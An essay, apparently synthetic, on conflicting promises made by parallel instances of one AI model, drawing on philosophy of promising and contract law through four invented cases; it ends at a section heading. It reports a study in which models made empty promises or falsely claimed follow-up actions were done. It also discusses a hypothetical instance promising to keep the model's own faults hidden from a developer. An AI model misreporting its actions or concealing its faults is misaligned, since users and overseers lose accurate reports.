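# Conflicting commitments made by simultaneous instances of one AI model

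## Model instances, promises and four test cases

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Training produces a very large file of numbers, called the weights, and anyone who has that file can run the model for as many people at once as their hardware allows. Each running conversation or task is an *instance* of the model. Instances of one model share its skills and manner, but an instance ordinarily cannot see what the others are writing. Two instances can therefore make incompatible promises to two different people without either instance lying, and nobody may notice until one of the promises is due. Someone then has to work out which promise is binding, who is bound by it, and what the disappointed person can claim.

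Firms with more than one salesperson have always faced a version of this problem, but with AI models it is also unclear how many parties are involved. When two clerks sell the same piano, everybody agrees that there are two clerks and one employer. When two instances of a model do it, one could count two promisors (the instances) or only one (either the model or the firm that deployed it). Whether the promises conflict at all can depend on the count.

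### One set of weights, many conversations

A model's weights stay fixed while it runs. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network runs once for each token. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how, at every layer, the attention mechanism (the part that moves information between positions in the text) computes a "key" and a "value" for each token. The key indexes the kind of information present at that token, and the value carries the information itself. The model stores both in the KV cache. When a later token arrives, the network forms a query, matches it against the stored keys and draws in the values whose keys match best. A price mentioned early in a conversation can therefore affect a sentence written much later.

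In Llama 3 70B, by Beckmann and Butlin's count, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier text (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions), and each link carries 128 numbers. They use this figure to argue against the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who holds that too little connects successive steps of a conversation for any lasting mind to span them. Whatever this implies about minds, there are no such links between separate conversations. Nothing one customer types reaches another customer's conversation, even when both run on the same weights, because each conversation has its own transcript (its context) and its own cache.

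Hardware can't be used to tell instances apart, because a single conversation may pass through servers in New York, Texas and California in turn, and a single processor may work on many conversations in parallel. So an instance is the conversation or task, wherever it runs. Beckmann and Butlin call this the virtual instance. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, defends a similar idea, a virtual entity tied to a conversation's thread of memory. If a service switches models halfway through a conversation, Chalmers's thread survives but the virtual instance doesn't.

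*The Artificial Self*, a paper on how AI systems model their own identity, points out that people can pause an instance, copy it, or roll it back to an earlier state and try again. They cannot do this with a human negotiator. After a rollback, the instance has no trace of anything that came later in the conversation, including any promise it made there, but the user still remembers the promise.

### Senses in which two instances are "the same"

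Whether Ana's shop assistant and Ben's shop assistant are the same AI depends on what “the same” means. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”*, a post written with AI safety in mind, distinguishes several senses, and two instances that serve one shop's customers are the same in some of them but not in others.

| Sense | What it asks | Two instances of one shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|
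| Pretraining | Do both come from one original training run? | Yes |
| Parameters | Are the weights identical? | Yes |
| Context | Do both have the same text in front of them? | Only the shop's opening instructions |
| Activations | Do both outputs follow from the same internal computations? | Only over those opening instructions |
| Memory | Can both use a common store of notes? | Only if the operator supplies one |
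| Reward | Did the two outputs share a score in training? | No, they are serving customers |
| Role in training | Did training give both the same kind of incentives? | Yes |

The rows on weights and training show why the two instances are likely to behave alike and will probably offer the same sort of promise when asked the same question. The rows on context and activations show why neither can take account of what the other has promised, since the overlap ends at the first word the customers type differently. This combination of similar dispositions and separate information is close to the worst for avoiding double promises.

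Memory is the factor an operator can change. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* suggests that people might treat all the contexts that use one memory bank as a single AI, with a common base of knowledge and more ability to form shared plans. If every instance recorded its promises in a shared ledger and checked it before making another, the second instance could see that the last piano had already been promised. But if both instances check the ledger before either writes to it, they will still promise the same piano twice. A ledger may also contain things that one party wanted kept out of it, which is a problem when the promise is one of secrecy.

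### What a promise is, and how it ends

To promise is to take on an obligation deliberately by telling someone that one is doing so. The promisor owes this obligation to the promisee in particular, and only the promisee can release the promisor from it. Ronquist's *Conventionalism and the Wrong of Promise Breaking* starts from roughly this account.

A promisee can easily release a promisor. If a friend promises a traveller a lift to the airport and the traveller says "don't bother, I'll take the train", the friend no longer has to drive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's explanation that a promise gives the promisee temporary authority over the promisor's will on one specific matter. The promisee can decline to use that authority. T. M. Scanlon's Principle F, which the encyclopedia also sets out, allows for release too,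 because someone who has deliberately given another person a wanted assurance that they will do something must do it unless that person consents to its not being done. Stephen Darwall argues that a promise also requires acceptance, so nobody can promise anything to a person who refuses the promise.

A promisor that has made two incompatible promises therefore cannot release itself from either one. It must ask the promisee to release it, and a release from one promisee does not affect the promise to the other, because each has authority only over the promise made to them. Thomas Hobbes noted the unusual case of a promise to oneself. He thought that someone who can both bind and release themselves is not bound at all.

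Philosophers disagree about where the obligation to keep a promise comes from, and their theories set quite different requirements for a promisor. On normative power theories, the promisor creates the obligation directly by an act of will, and Joseph Raz allows that institutions as well as people can have this power. Conventionalists such as John Rawls treat a promise as a move in a social practice, as a home run is a move in baseball. On expectation theories, breaking a promise is wrong because the promisor raised an expectation and then disappointed it. In Scanlon's version, the promisor must also intend to give assurance, the promisee must know this, and each must know that the other knows. Margaret Gilbert treats a promise as a joint commitment of both parties. A firm can meet most of these requirements fairly easily. An instance that will stop running in ten minutes can certainly raise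 an expectation, but it fits some of the theories awkwardly.

Computer scientists also use "promise" in a weaker sense. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) defines a promise as a one-sided statement of intent that obliges nobody. By this definition, two instances that promise the same piano to two buyers have made two forecasts, one of which will be wrong. The harder questions arise only when a promise creates an obligation to someone.

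A notation from research on software agents keeps the parts of such an obligation separate. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, write a commitment as

$$c = \langle x, y, \varphi, \alpha, \rho, \delta \rangle$$

where the debtor $x$ owes the creditor $y$ the action $\alpha$ once the condition $\varphi$ holds, within the time window $\delta$, unless $\rho$ releases the debtor. Almost everything in this subject turns on what to write for $x$.

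Tang and colleagues study a related failure that is distinct from conflict. An *empty* commitment is one that nothing in the instance's tools or set-up can carry out, such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that runs only when the user writes. They sent 293 requests for follow-up actions to models in five set-ups. When the models had no tools and no information about their own set-up, four small open-weight models made an empty promise, or falsely reported the action as done, in 45.9% of responses. The frontier model they tested, GPT-6.1 Sol, did so in 4.4%, though it also graded the responses. Where no tool could do the job, telling the small models the facts of their situation cut their failures nearly in half.

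A checker can catch an empty promise by looking at one reply and one configuration, because the promise was impossible to keep when the instance made it. Incompatible promises pass that test because the model could keep either one alone, so the checker has to compare the two conversations to find the conflict.

### Who might be the promisor

The party bound by a promise could be the instance, the model or the operator. The instance produced the words and has the conversation in its context, but it may never run again and owns nothing. The model is common to all the instances and persists after a conversation ends. However, Beckmann and Butlin report Chalmers's objections that a model is an abstract function, that it does not change during a conversation as an instance does, and that its behavior varies too much between contexts for it to have a steady character. The model also keeps no record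 of a promise made in a conversation. The operator, the person or firm that deployed the instances, has the stock and the money and can receive complaints, but may well not know that a promise was made.

*The Artificial Self* divides AI identity more finely, listing six places to draw its boundary: the weights, the persona, the single conversation, the model together with its tools and memory, the lineage of successive models, and the collective of all instances running at once. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home assistant that spawns seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and ask whether the result is one AI agent or eighteen. Current systems are close to this, and they cite Kimi K2.5, whose maker says it can direct up to 100 sub-agents. They want the law to settle both a "thin" identity, which ties each act to a human, and a "thick"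 one, which distinguishes AI actors from one another. For conflicts between promises, it matters most whether the promisor is present in both conversations. Like the model, the persona and the collective usually are, but a single instance is not.

### Whether an AI can promise at all

This is disputed, and much of the argument so far has been about assertion, which is simpler than promising. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that to make assertions, a speaker must be open to sanction by those it deals with, because assertion is a practice with norms. In their view, language models fail this requirement, though people can use them to make assertions by proxy. If the requirement holds for assertion, it seems at least as plausible for promising, since the point of a promise is that the other party may hold the speaker to it. *The Artificial Self* raises the same worry from the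 AI's perspective, asking how anyone could hold it accountable for failing to follow through.

Others are more open to treating chatbots as speakers in their own right. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, reject the proxy account and call chatbots "proto-assertors", a category based on how the capacity for assertion develops. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that promises always generate commitments, and that treating the chatbot as somebody's proxy does not identify a person who has those commitments. Either these machines do not really speak, then, or people must widen their notion of responsibility to include them. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, goes furthest, arguing that an AI system can be an accountable agent if it is committed strongly enough to the relevant norms,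 and that experiments could establish whether it is.

A promise can bind a firm that operates an AI model even if the model itself cannot promise anything, just as a signature stamp can bind a company without having intentions. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafted the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) for states to adopt. Under Article 7, the parties to a contract may agree on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated system's action is. If they have not, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. In Minnesota, a statute already in force, *Automated Transactions*, allows an individual and an "electronic agent" to form a contract with each other.

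Firms can also be liable for what a chatbot says when no contract is involved. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a commentary on a Canadian decision, quotes the tribunal's reply to an airline that had denied responsibility for its chatbot's advice. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called that a remarkable submission and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The airline was liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning a careless false statement that someone relied on, so the case helps establish who is responsible for an instance's words but is little help in deciding which of two promises to perform.

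The statutes have the same limit. Minnesota's statute leaves the terms of the contract to other applicable law, and Article 7 does the same for the legal consequences of attribution. Attributing both promises to the operator therefore does not resolve the conflict, because the operator still has only one piano.

### Four cases

Four invented cases separate the difficulties. They differ in what makes the promises clash and in who could plausibly have made them.

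**Case 1: the last unit.** A shop has one unit of a product left. One instance of its model promises the unit to Ana for $900, and another promises it to Ben for $950. Neither instance had access to the other's conversation. The shop can keep either promise but not both. According to the instances' logs, Ana's promise came two seconds before Ben's, so the shop's choice would depend on whether it favoured the earlier promise or the higher price. The recorded order may also be wrong, because the times come from separate logs whose clocks may not be synchronised.

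**Case 2: the pool of hours.** A consultancy has 100 hours of work available, and three instances each promise 40 hours to a different client. Any two of the promises total 80 hours and can both be kept, but all three total 120 and cannot. A check that only compares promises in pairs will therefore miss the conflict. No single promise can be identified as the cause, because withdrawing any one of the three would resolve the conflict. The consultancy could also serve all three clients if one agreed to take 20 hours instead of 40.

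In both of these cases, the promises conflict because there is only one unit or only 100 hours. This is true whether we count the instances, the model or the operator as the promisor. But if we count each instance separately, each has made only one promise, so no single promisor owes two things that it cannot do together.

**Case 3: the resignation.** An employee tells one instance about a plan to resign, and the instance promises to keep it secret. Another instance of the same model promises the employer that it will report any departure it learns of.

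Suppose first that each instance is its own promisor. The instance that talked to the employee knows about the resignation and has promised only silence, so it keeps its promise by staying silent. The employer's instance has promised to report a departure if it learns of one, which is the condition $\varphi$ in the notation. It has learned of none, so it keeps its promise by doing nothing. Both promisees get what they were promised, though the employer may feel otherwise, and there is no conflict.

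Now suppose that the model made both promises. What it learned about the resignation in one conversation then meets the condition of its promise to report in the other, so it owes both the report and silence. The same follows if an outside software vendor operates both instances and is the promisor, provided that what one instance learns counts as something the vendor has learned. These promises therefore conflict only if one promisor made both. If the employer is the operator, attributing both promises to the operator turns the promise to report into a promise from the employer to itself, and Hobbes's objection applies.

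Shared memory makes the case harder but doesn't change that result. If the first instance saves its notes where the second can read them, the second may well learn of the resignation and have to report it. On the separate-promisor view, the second would keep its own promise by reporting the resignation. But the first may have broken its promise by writing the note.

**Case 4: the model's own faults.** One instance promises a developer that the model will report its own faults at once. Another promises a researcher writing a paper on those faults that the model will stay silent about them until publication. No operator has authorised either promise, or led the developer or the researcher to believe that it had. Lawyers therefore could not rely on apparent authority, the power to bind that comes from such a belief.

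The operator is therefore ruled out as the party making the promises, and it would be hard to bring back under Article 7 because nobody was using the system to make them. That leaves the instance or the model. Both promises are about what the model will do in every conversation it has. If the instances are separate agents, each has promised the conduct of others. Tang and colleagues treat that as a form of empty commitment, on the established ground that one agent cannot directly commit another, so the two promises would not conflict. If instead each instance can speak for the model, the model owes the developer an immediate report and the researcher silence, and the promises conflict the first time it finds a fault before the paper is out. The developer could agree to wait, or the researcher could agree to early disclosure, but neither knows that there is anyone to ask.

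## Moral arguments on whether conflicting promises both bind

Hobbes thought that only the first of two conflicting promises binds. "A former Covenant, makes voyd a later," he wrote in the chapter of *Leviathan* (1651) titled *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*. He reasoned that a promise transfers a right from the promisor to someone else, and nobody can transfer a right they have already given away. On this view, if the shop promised its last unit to Ana and then to Ben, only Ana acquired a right to it.

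Hobbes was making two independent claims here. The first, *exclusivity*, is that two incompatible promises cannot both bind. The second, *priority*, is that the earlier promise takes precedence. Someone could accept exclusivity and reject priority by holding that only the more important promise binds, whatever its date. Someone could also accept priority without exclusivity, by holding that both promises bind but the promisor should keep the older one. Exclusivity matters more to Ben, the disappointed customer, because if it is true, the shop's promise to him never bound and so was not broken. If both promises bind, the shop breaks one whatever it does.

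### Giving away a right

Suppose someone promises to have lunch with a friend. Before promising, they could go or stay away without wronging anybody. On the transfer view of promising, the promise transfers that choice to the friend. Hobbes likewise describes release from a promise as transferring the right back.

A generation earlier, Grotius had written in *On Promises* that a promise to give something is like parting with property, and a promise to do something is like parting with a portion of one's liberty. Either way, the promise can't extend beyond the promisor's own rights. Case 1 fits the comparison with property well because there is one unit and only one person can have it. Case 4 fits it less well because both promises are about what the model will say, and it's not obvious what the model would have used up by making the first.

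Thomas Pink argues that the transfer view commits its supporters to exclusivity and priority, and he finds both claims implausible. Seana Shiffrin (2011) denies that the view carries these commitments. Owens (2016) reports their disagreement in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations* and suggests a reason to doubt priority even for property, which is that perhaps a later transfer can cancel an earlier one if nobody has yet delivered the goods. Hobbes distinguished passing the right to a thing from handing over the thing.

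A looser version of the view holds that people can bind themselves because they have a natural right to run their own lives, without claiming that anything literally moves from one person to another. Shiffrin and Gary Watson take roughly this position. They deny that promises to do something immoral in itself are valid, but allow that conflicting promises sometimes are. In *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism*, a 2007 draft, Shiffrin bases the power to promise on the role promises play in human relationships. People have more than one relationship, so there is no particular reason to expect this power to run out after one use.

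Grotius did not apply Hobbes's rule to his own hardest example either. In *On Treaties and on Engagements Made by Delegates Exceeding their Power*, he asks which of two allies a state should help when both call on it. The state owes no help in an unjust war. If both allies are fighting just wars against outsiders, it should supply men or money under the rule for personal creditors, which presumably means dividing them between the allies. Help that cannot be divided goes to the ally with the oldest treaty, unless a later treaty created a more binding engagement. The question would not arise if the older treaty voided the newer one, so Grotius is treating both promises as binding and using dates to choose between them only when the promisor cannot split what it owes. By that reasoning, the shop should prefer Ana, while the consultancy in Case 2 should consider dividing its 100 hours.

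Owens doubts that promises transfer rights at all. In *Does a Promise Transfer a Right?*, he repairs the transfer view, then argues that an objection from Hume defeats even the repaired version. If he is right, Hobbes's argument loses its main premise. Exclusivity could still be true for another reason, so Owens also argues against it directly.

### Signs that a promise still binds

Owens starts from ordinary life and looks for three signs of an obligation. First, it makes sense for someone to act simply because they are obliged to. Second, it makes sense for them to leave certain considerations out of the decision. For example, someone who has promised to go on holiday with a friend should not weigh a better invitation that arrives later, although a serious injury would still count. Third, guilt and blame are normally appropriate if someone breaks the obligation.

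Owens thinks a person can be obliged to do something even if it is not what they ought, all things considered, to do. He follows H. L. A. Hart, who thought that people can say without contradiction that they have an obligation to someone but ought not to perform it, for instance because performing it would cause suffering. Owens agrees that it cannot be true both that a person ought to do something and that they ought not to, but he thinks a person can be obliged to do something and also obliged not to do it.

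Owens argues against priority with the example of someone who promises to have lunch with a friend and later promises to help John move house at the same time. John cannot move without the help. Owens says that the lunch promise's earlier date counts for something, but that John's need counts for more, so the promisor ought to help him. Hobbes assumed that people ought to do what they are obliged to do, so he cannot say that only the earlier promise binds.

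A defender of exclusivity might give up priority and say that the promise to John cancelled the promise of lunch. Owens checks whether the signs of obligation have gone, and they haven't:

1. Turning up for lunch simply because one had promised would be a mistake, but an intelligible one.
2. The promisor should still ignore their own convenience when choosing between the friend and John.
3. It would be appropriate to feel guilty about the missed lunch and to ask the friend's forgiveness.

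So the lunch promise still binds, even though the promisor is right to break it.

The argument rests mostly on guilt, and Owens supports it with a starker pair of cases. In the first, someone has too little of a life-saving drug for a group of equally deserving strangers. They will feel awful about those they cannot save, but they have not wronged them, so they may ask for understanding but do not need forgiveness. In the second, they have promised the drug to one group and then learn that it would save more lives elsewhere. Even if they are sure they should save the greater number, Owens thinks they will feel a different sort of distress, because they are wronging the people they promised. They would much prefer that a natural event made the promise impossible to keep. If a good enough justification dissolved the promise, they should not care whether they broke it for that reason or a natural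 event stopped them from keeping it. Owens concludes that a justification protects them from blame but does not remove the wrong.

A sceptic could reply that decent people often feel guilty when they have done nothing wrong. Owens allows that a theory of promising might show these reactions to be mistaken, but he claims that the leading theories he examines fail to do so, and that we therefore have no good reason to discount the reactions. A better theory would weaken this argument.

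A test based on guilt is also awkward to apply to a shop, which has no feelings. Whether an instance has any is a separate dispute. But Ana and Ben can each reasonably say that the shop wronged them by selling to the other, and each can forgive it or refuse to. The other two signs are easy to apply. It makes sense for the shop to deliver to Ana because it promised to, and that promise should exclude considerations like Ben's extra $50. On this test, both promises bind the shop.

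A follower of Hobbes could use Shiffrin's suggestion about immoral promises to explain Ben's grievance without admitting that the shop's promise to him binds. She says that someone who promises to help rob a bank takes on no obligation, but commits a wrong of misrepresentation by claiming to take on an obligation they could not have. Ben's complaint could also be about misrepresentation. Owens replies that if the promisee releases the promisor before the robbery, the promisor is better off, even though the misrepresentation has already happened, because they can no longer commit the further wrong of breaking their word. Likewise, if Ben writes to cancel before the shop has delivered to anyone, the shop has escaped something naturally described as breaking a promise.

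### Which promise to keep

If both promises bind, the shop still has to choose. In *The Point of Promises*, Riedener and Schwind offer a way to compare them. They think every valid promise communicates a reason to do the promised thing for the promisee's sake, which they call its point. The promise strengthens that reason and protects it against some competing reasons. A promise to look after someone's horse therefore binds more strongly than a promise to look after their thyme, and a violinist's promise not to play on Sundays weakens as the neighbour who asked for it goes deaf.

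On this account, Ben's higher price does not strengthen his claim, because the extra money benefits the shop rather than him. But if Ana had told her instance that she needed the unit for a job on Friday, and Ben had said that he wanted a spare, the shop should keep its promise to Ana even if it had promised the unit to Ben first.

The account can also eliminate some conflicts. Riedener and Schwind describe someone who promises to wear a red jacket so that a friend can spot her in a crowd. If she tells the friend in time, she may wear an equally conspicuous yellow coat instead. Likewise, if an identical unit from another supplier would suit Ana just as well, the shop can keep its promise by getting her one. But the shop would need her agreement to substitute a very different product, even one of equal value.

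In Case 4, the strength of the two promises depends on how harmful the fault is. The promise to the developer is meant to get faults fixed, and the promise to the researcher is presumably meant to protect the paper. A harmless formatting error can probably wait until the paper is published, but a fault that leaks users' data should not, whichever promise the model made first.

Philosophers who think that immoral promises do not bind could raise a deeper objection to the researcher's promise, namely that a promise to hide a dangerous fault was never valid. Owens considers a more everyday case, in which a member of a philosophy department has promised the chair not to tell anyone that the department has little chance of a new post, although the department ought to know. He doubts that there is a clear line between promises whose immorality makes them void and promises that merely conflict with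 another obligation. If there is no such line, the promise of silence may bind even when the model ought to report the fault at once.

### Whether a consistent morality can require both

Hobbes is not the only source of opposition to conflicting obligations. Kant, Mill and W. D. Ross all assumed that a good moral theory would leave no genuine dilemmas, and later philosophers have tried to prove that dilemmas are impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* sets out two such proofs. Let $A$ be "the shop gives the unit to Ana" and $B$ be "the shop gives the unit to Ben", and read $O$ as "the shop ought to bring it about that". Both proofs start from the claim that the shop ought to do each and cannot do both:

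$$OA, \qquad OB, \qquad \neg C(A \wedge B)$$

The first proof adds two principles. One is that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden:

$$OA \rightarrow \neg O\neg A$$

The other is that if an obligatory act necessarily brings something else with it, that is obligatory too:

$$\Box(A \rightarrow B) \rightarrow (OA \rightarrow OB)$$

If the shop gives the unit to Ben, it cannot give it to Ana. Since the shop ought to give it to Ben, it ought not to give it to Ana ($O\neg A$). But the shop also ought to give it to her, which contradicts the principle that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

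The second proof uses the principles that "ought" implies "can" and that someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. It follows that the shop ought to give the unit to both customers, and therefore that it can, which is false.

These claims can't all be true, so at least one must be rejected. Bernard Williams rejected the step from "ought to do each" to "ought to do both". Others rejected "ought implies can". Opponents of dilemmas keep all of the principles and deny that $OA$ and $OB$ are both true. When the claims on the agent are evenly matched, they say that the agent's real duty is to do one or the other, $O(A \vee B)$. On this view, the shop must serve one of the two customers and does nothing wrong whichever it serves. Most people think this way about a rescuer who can reach only one of two swimmers.

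The rescuer, however, has promised the swimmers nothing. An either-or duty is a plausible account of what the shop ought to do, but it leaves out the separate claims of Ana and Ben, neither of whom accepted a promise that the shop would serve one or the other. Given Hart's distinction, the opponents of dilemmas may well be right if $O$ means "ought, all things considered". But if it means "owes it to someone", the principle that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden loses much of its appeal, since a shop can owe Ana the unit and also owe it to Ben not to give it to her. Owens can therefore accept the proofs as proofs about "ought" and still hold that both promises bind.

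Both proofs are also about a single agent, so they do not apply if each instance is a separate promisor that has made only one promise. Someone who believes dilemmas are impossible therefore has a reason to count instances separately, though this would be an odd way to decide who made a promise.

Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that moral dilemmas can arise even when the underlying rules are consistent. She called a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which everyone can obey all of them in all circumstances. "Keep your promises" meets this test because there are worlds in which promises never clash. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this offers little help to someone whose promises clash in the actual world. But by her definition, two incompatible promises in a shop's logs don't prove that its rules contradict each other.

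### What each promisee expected

Expectation theories also support the view that both promises bind, but for a different reason. Under Scanlon's Principle F, only the promisee's consent or a special justification excuses the promisor, and the principle does not mention what the promisor has told anyone else. Ana and Ben have each received an assurance, and the two-second gap between them does not change what either expects. The conflict itself might count as a special justification for disappointing one of them, but that would not determine which one.

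Expectation theorists disagree about what the promisee must have at stake, which affects how they would compare the two customers. Zhang (2015), in *Promissory Obligation and Its Structure of Justification*, explains that Scanlon separates the value of preventing losses from the value of being assured, and bases promises on assurance. On this view, Ben has a complaint even if he loses nothing when the promise is broken. Judith Jarvis Thomson's version, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, emphasizes reliance. A promise invites the promisee to make plans around it, and breaking it wrongs the promisee only if they suffer some actual loss. On her view, if Ben has hired a van and Ana has done nothing, his claim is stronger, although hers is older.

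Theories that say promises bind because of the expectations they raise have a weakness that matters for AI models in particular. Scanlon discusses a "profligate pal" who has broken so many promises that nobody believes the next one. Under these theories, the pal seems to owe nothing, which is hard to accept. Similarly, if a shop's AI instances regularly sold the same stock twice, its customers would learn to expect little, and the shop's promises would bind it less the more of them it broke. Theories that base the obligation on the act of promising avoid this result.

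Theories that treat promising as a social practice leave it more open whether conflicting promises both bind. If the rules of promising bind because the practice is useful, the answer depends on which rule works better, and Owens accepts that logic cannot settle this. He thinks people also value having authority over what others owe them, often even when the promises giving them that authority conflict with other promises. If only usefulness matters, though, the best rule for a shopkeeper who makes ten promises a day might not be the best rule for a model that makes ten thousand.

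### Whether someone must be at fault

Owens attributes to Philippa Foot and Thomson the view that a person can do wrong whichever promise they keep, but only if they were already at fault. On this view, a conscientious person would never be in that position. For example, someone who knowingly borrows more than they can repay will wrong whichever lender they fail to repay, but they were already at fault for borrowing so much.

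Alan Donagan defended a similar position, which he took from Thomas Aquinas. He thought that a sound moral system could require two incompatible acts only of someone who had already broken its rules, for example by knowingly making conflicting promises. If promises turn out to conflict through bad luck, a defender of Donagan can say that a promise carries an unstated condition and lapses if the promisor cannot keep it without wronging someone else. But Ana's and Ben's promises both carry that condition, so each lapses if the other stands. The condition doesn't determine which one gives way, so its defenders need a further rule, such as priority.

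Marcus, by contrast, held that two promises can be in real conflict without anyone being to blame. Someone can make both in good faith, with every reason to think them compatible, and then find that unforeseeable events have made it impossible to keep both. Owens agrees that people can have conflicting obligations through no fault of their own, but for pairs of promises his examples support this less well than hers. In his house-moving case, the promisor forgot or ignored the lunch. In his drug case, the promisor is blameless, but only one of the conflicting obligations comes from a promise.

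Case 1 fits it too, if we look only at the instances. Neither forgot anything, and neither could have looked at the other's conversation. Thomson's position on a related case suggests that Ben was not at fault either. She thinks a promise to lend someone a book still binds if the book turns out to belong to a third party, and Owens suggests this is probably because the promisee had no way of knowing. Ben, likewise, did not know about Ana. Owens also argues that the promise to Ben could bind even if he had known, since keeping promises compatible is normally the promisor's job.

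But the shop chose to run many instances that could all promise items from the same stock without seeing one another's promises. If the shop is the promisor, that choice looks much like the reckless borrowing. Foot and Thomson could then say that the shop wrongs someone whatever it does, because it should never have set things up this way.

How serious the fault is depends on what the shop could foresee and what a shared record would have cost. A double promise is nearly predictable when a shop has one unit left and fifty open conversations. A shop that kept a shared record, checked it before every promise, and suffered a brief and unusual failure at the wrong moment would be close to Marcus's blameless promisor. Foot and Thomson would have to say that at least one of that shop's options wrongs nobody, while Owens would say that one customer still has something to forgive. Marcus also thought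 that real dilemmas give people a reason to arrange their lives and institutions so that fewer arise. On that view, the shop has a reason to build a shared record even before any customer has lost out.

The conflict in Case 4 is harder to blame on anyone. The operator might not have foreseen promises about disclosing faults, though it could perhaps have instructed every instance not to make promises on the model's behalf. If the model is the promisor, it is difficult to blame for the arrangement, because it does not control how many instances run or what they share. Its instances may still have been careless to promise what every other instance would do.

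### Promising without knowing what others have promised

Liberman's *Permissible Promise-Making Under Uncertainty* is relevant to whether an instance should make a promise at all when it cannot see the others' promises. It sets four conditions for making a promise permissibly. The promise must be for a permissible end, it must not deceive, the promisor must make it in good faith with a firm commitment to performing, and the promisor must have a realistic view of what they can do. A teacher who promises to mark 100 students' papers in a day fails the last condition. One who promises to mark 10 meets it, even if bad news that day then keeps them from marking the papers.

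Liberman thinks that uncertainty about outside events is compatible with all four conditions, but that doubt about one's own strength of will is not. If each instance is its own promisor, the activity of the other instances is an outside matter. If the shop is the promisor, the instance is uncertain about what the shop itself has already promised. This is different from weakness of will, but a promisor that doesn't know its own commitments has a poor basis for assuring anyone.

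Either way, the promisor must blamelessly believe that it will be able to perform, and here the numbers matter. Suppose that $n$ other instances are discussing the last unit, and that each independently has a chance $q$ of having already promised it. The chance that the unit is still free is

$$(1 - q)^n$$

If each of 50 other conversations has a 2% chance of promising the same unit, the chance that none of them does is about 36%. An instance that promises the unit outright is then more like the teacher with 100 papers than the one with 10. With two other conversations, the chance is about 96%, and the promise seems reasonable. An instance usually cannot see how many others are running, so it cannot do this calculation. The operator can, and could tell its instances when they may promise outright. Otherwise, an instance can make a weaker promise, such as "I'll reserve it for you if the stock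 system confirms that it's free", which it can keep whatever the others have done.

The promises in Case 4 do much worse, because neither instance can inform the others, let alone direct them. It is hard to see how either could realistically believe that its promise would be kept.

Liberman assumes that a promise can bind even if nobody should have made it, although some philosophers would say that such an attempt at promising fails. On Liberman's assumption, the instance's bad judgement gives Ben a second complaint without removing his first.

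### What the promisor owes the loser

Liberman (2020) notes that philosophers widely accept that a more important obligation can override a promise. Even so, a promisor who rightly breaks a promise usually still owes the promisee something. Owens says that someone who breaks a promise to a friend to help John move house owes the friend an explanation and perhaps a free lunch. The friend has also been wronged, so there is something to apologise for.

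Hobbes held that if a covenant was valid when made, and performance proves impossible after both sides had thought it possible, the promisor owes the value of the thing promised. If even that is impossible, they owe an honest effort to perform as much as they can. Suppose that the shop delivers to Ben, and Ana has to buy the same product elsewhere for $980, which is $80 more than the shop promised her. Ben paid the shop only $50 more than Ana would have, so if the shop compensates her in full, it loses $30 by taking the higher price.

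Under Hobbes's rule, Ben has no such claim if the shop delivers to Ana, because his covenant was void from the start. Grotius, however, says that a promisor who carelessly failed to check the facts must repair the resulting damage, and that this duty comes from the injury and not from the promise. Ben could therefore recover the cost of the van he hired even if the promise to him never bound the shop, but probably not the value of the bargain he had hoped for. If both promises bind, as Owens argues, Ben can claim that value too, without having to show that anyone was careless.

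The shop may owe Ben more than money. Riedener and Schwind point out that some broken promises leave a duty to do the next best thing. A father who promised his children to give up tobacco and then smokes at a party must apologise and go back to not smoking. Other broken promises leave no such duty. Someone whose affair ended a relationship, for example, does not owe their former partner celibacy. They think this depends on whether the reason behind the promise still holds after the breach. Ben still wants the product after Ana has collected hers, so the shop should offer him the next unit to arrive, at the price it promised. If he had needed it for an event that has passed, the offer would be worth little to him.

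Prompt notice probably matters most, because a customer who hears at once can still buy elsewhere. In Case 1, the shop can give notice without harming anyone. Giving notice is harder in Case 4. If the model reports a fault to the developer, it can tell the researcher that it has done so, apologise, and perhaps help to publish the paper sooner. If it stays silent for the researcher's sake, it owes the developer an explanation for the delay, but it cannot give one before publication without revealing the fault.

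## Legal rules that prefer the earlier claim

A court that hears Ana and Ben can order the shop to compensate either of them, but it can award the unit to only one. When a seller sells the same thing twice, property law starts from the rule *nemo dat quod non habet* (nobody can give what they do not have). This resembles Hobbes's view that an earlier covenant makes a later one void. As Kochan explains in *Dealing with Dirty Deeds*, someone who sold a house yesterday has no right to sell it again today.

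The first buyer prevails because the first sale takes ownership away from the seller. The seller then has no ownership to pass on, so a second buyer gets none, however honest they are and however much they paid. Under the common law, the first buyer of a piece of land therefore owned it against everyone who bought later. The second buyer could at best sue the seller for breaking a promise about ownership, or perhaps for fraud.

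These rules depend on the first deal having transferred ownership. Open Casebook's *Deeds and Recording Acts* describes an owner who signs a deed, the document that transfers land, but leaves it in a drawer and then sells the land to somebody else. The person named in the first deed never became the owner, because nobody delivered the deed. A bare promise to sell is weaker still, because in property law a seller who has only promised to sell usually still owns the thing and can transfer it to someone else. Hobbes could give the earlier promise priority because he thought that the promise itself transferred a right.

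### Recording statutes

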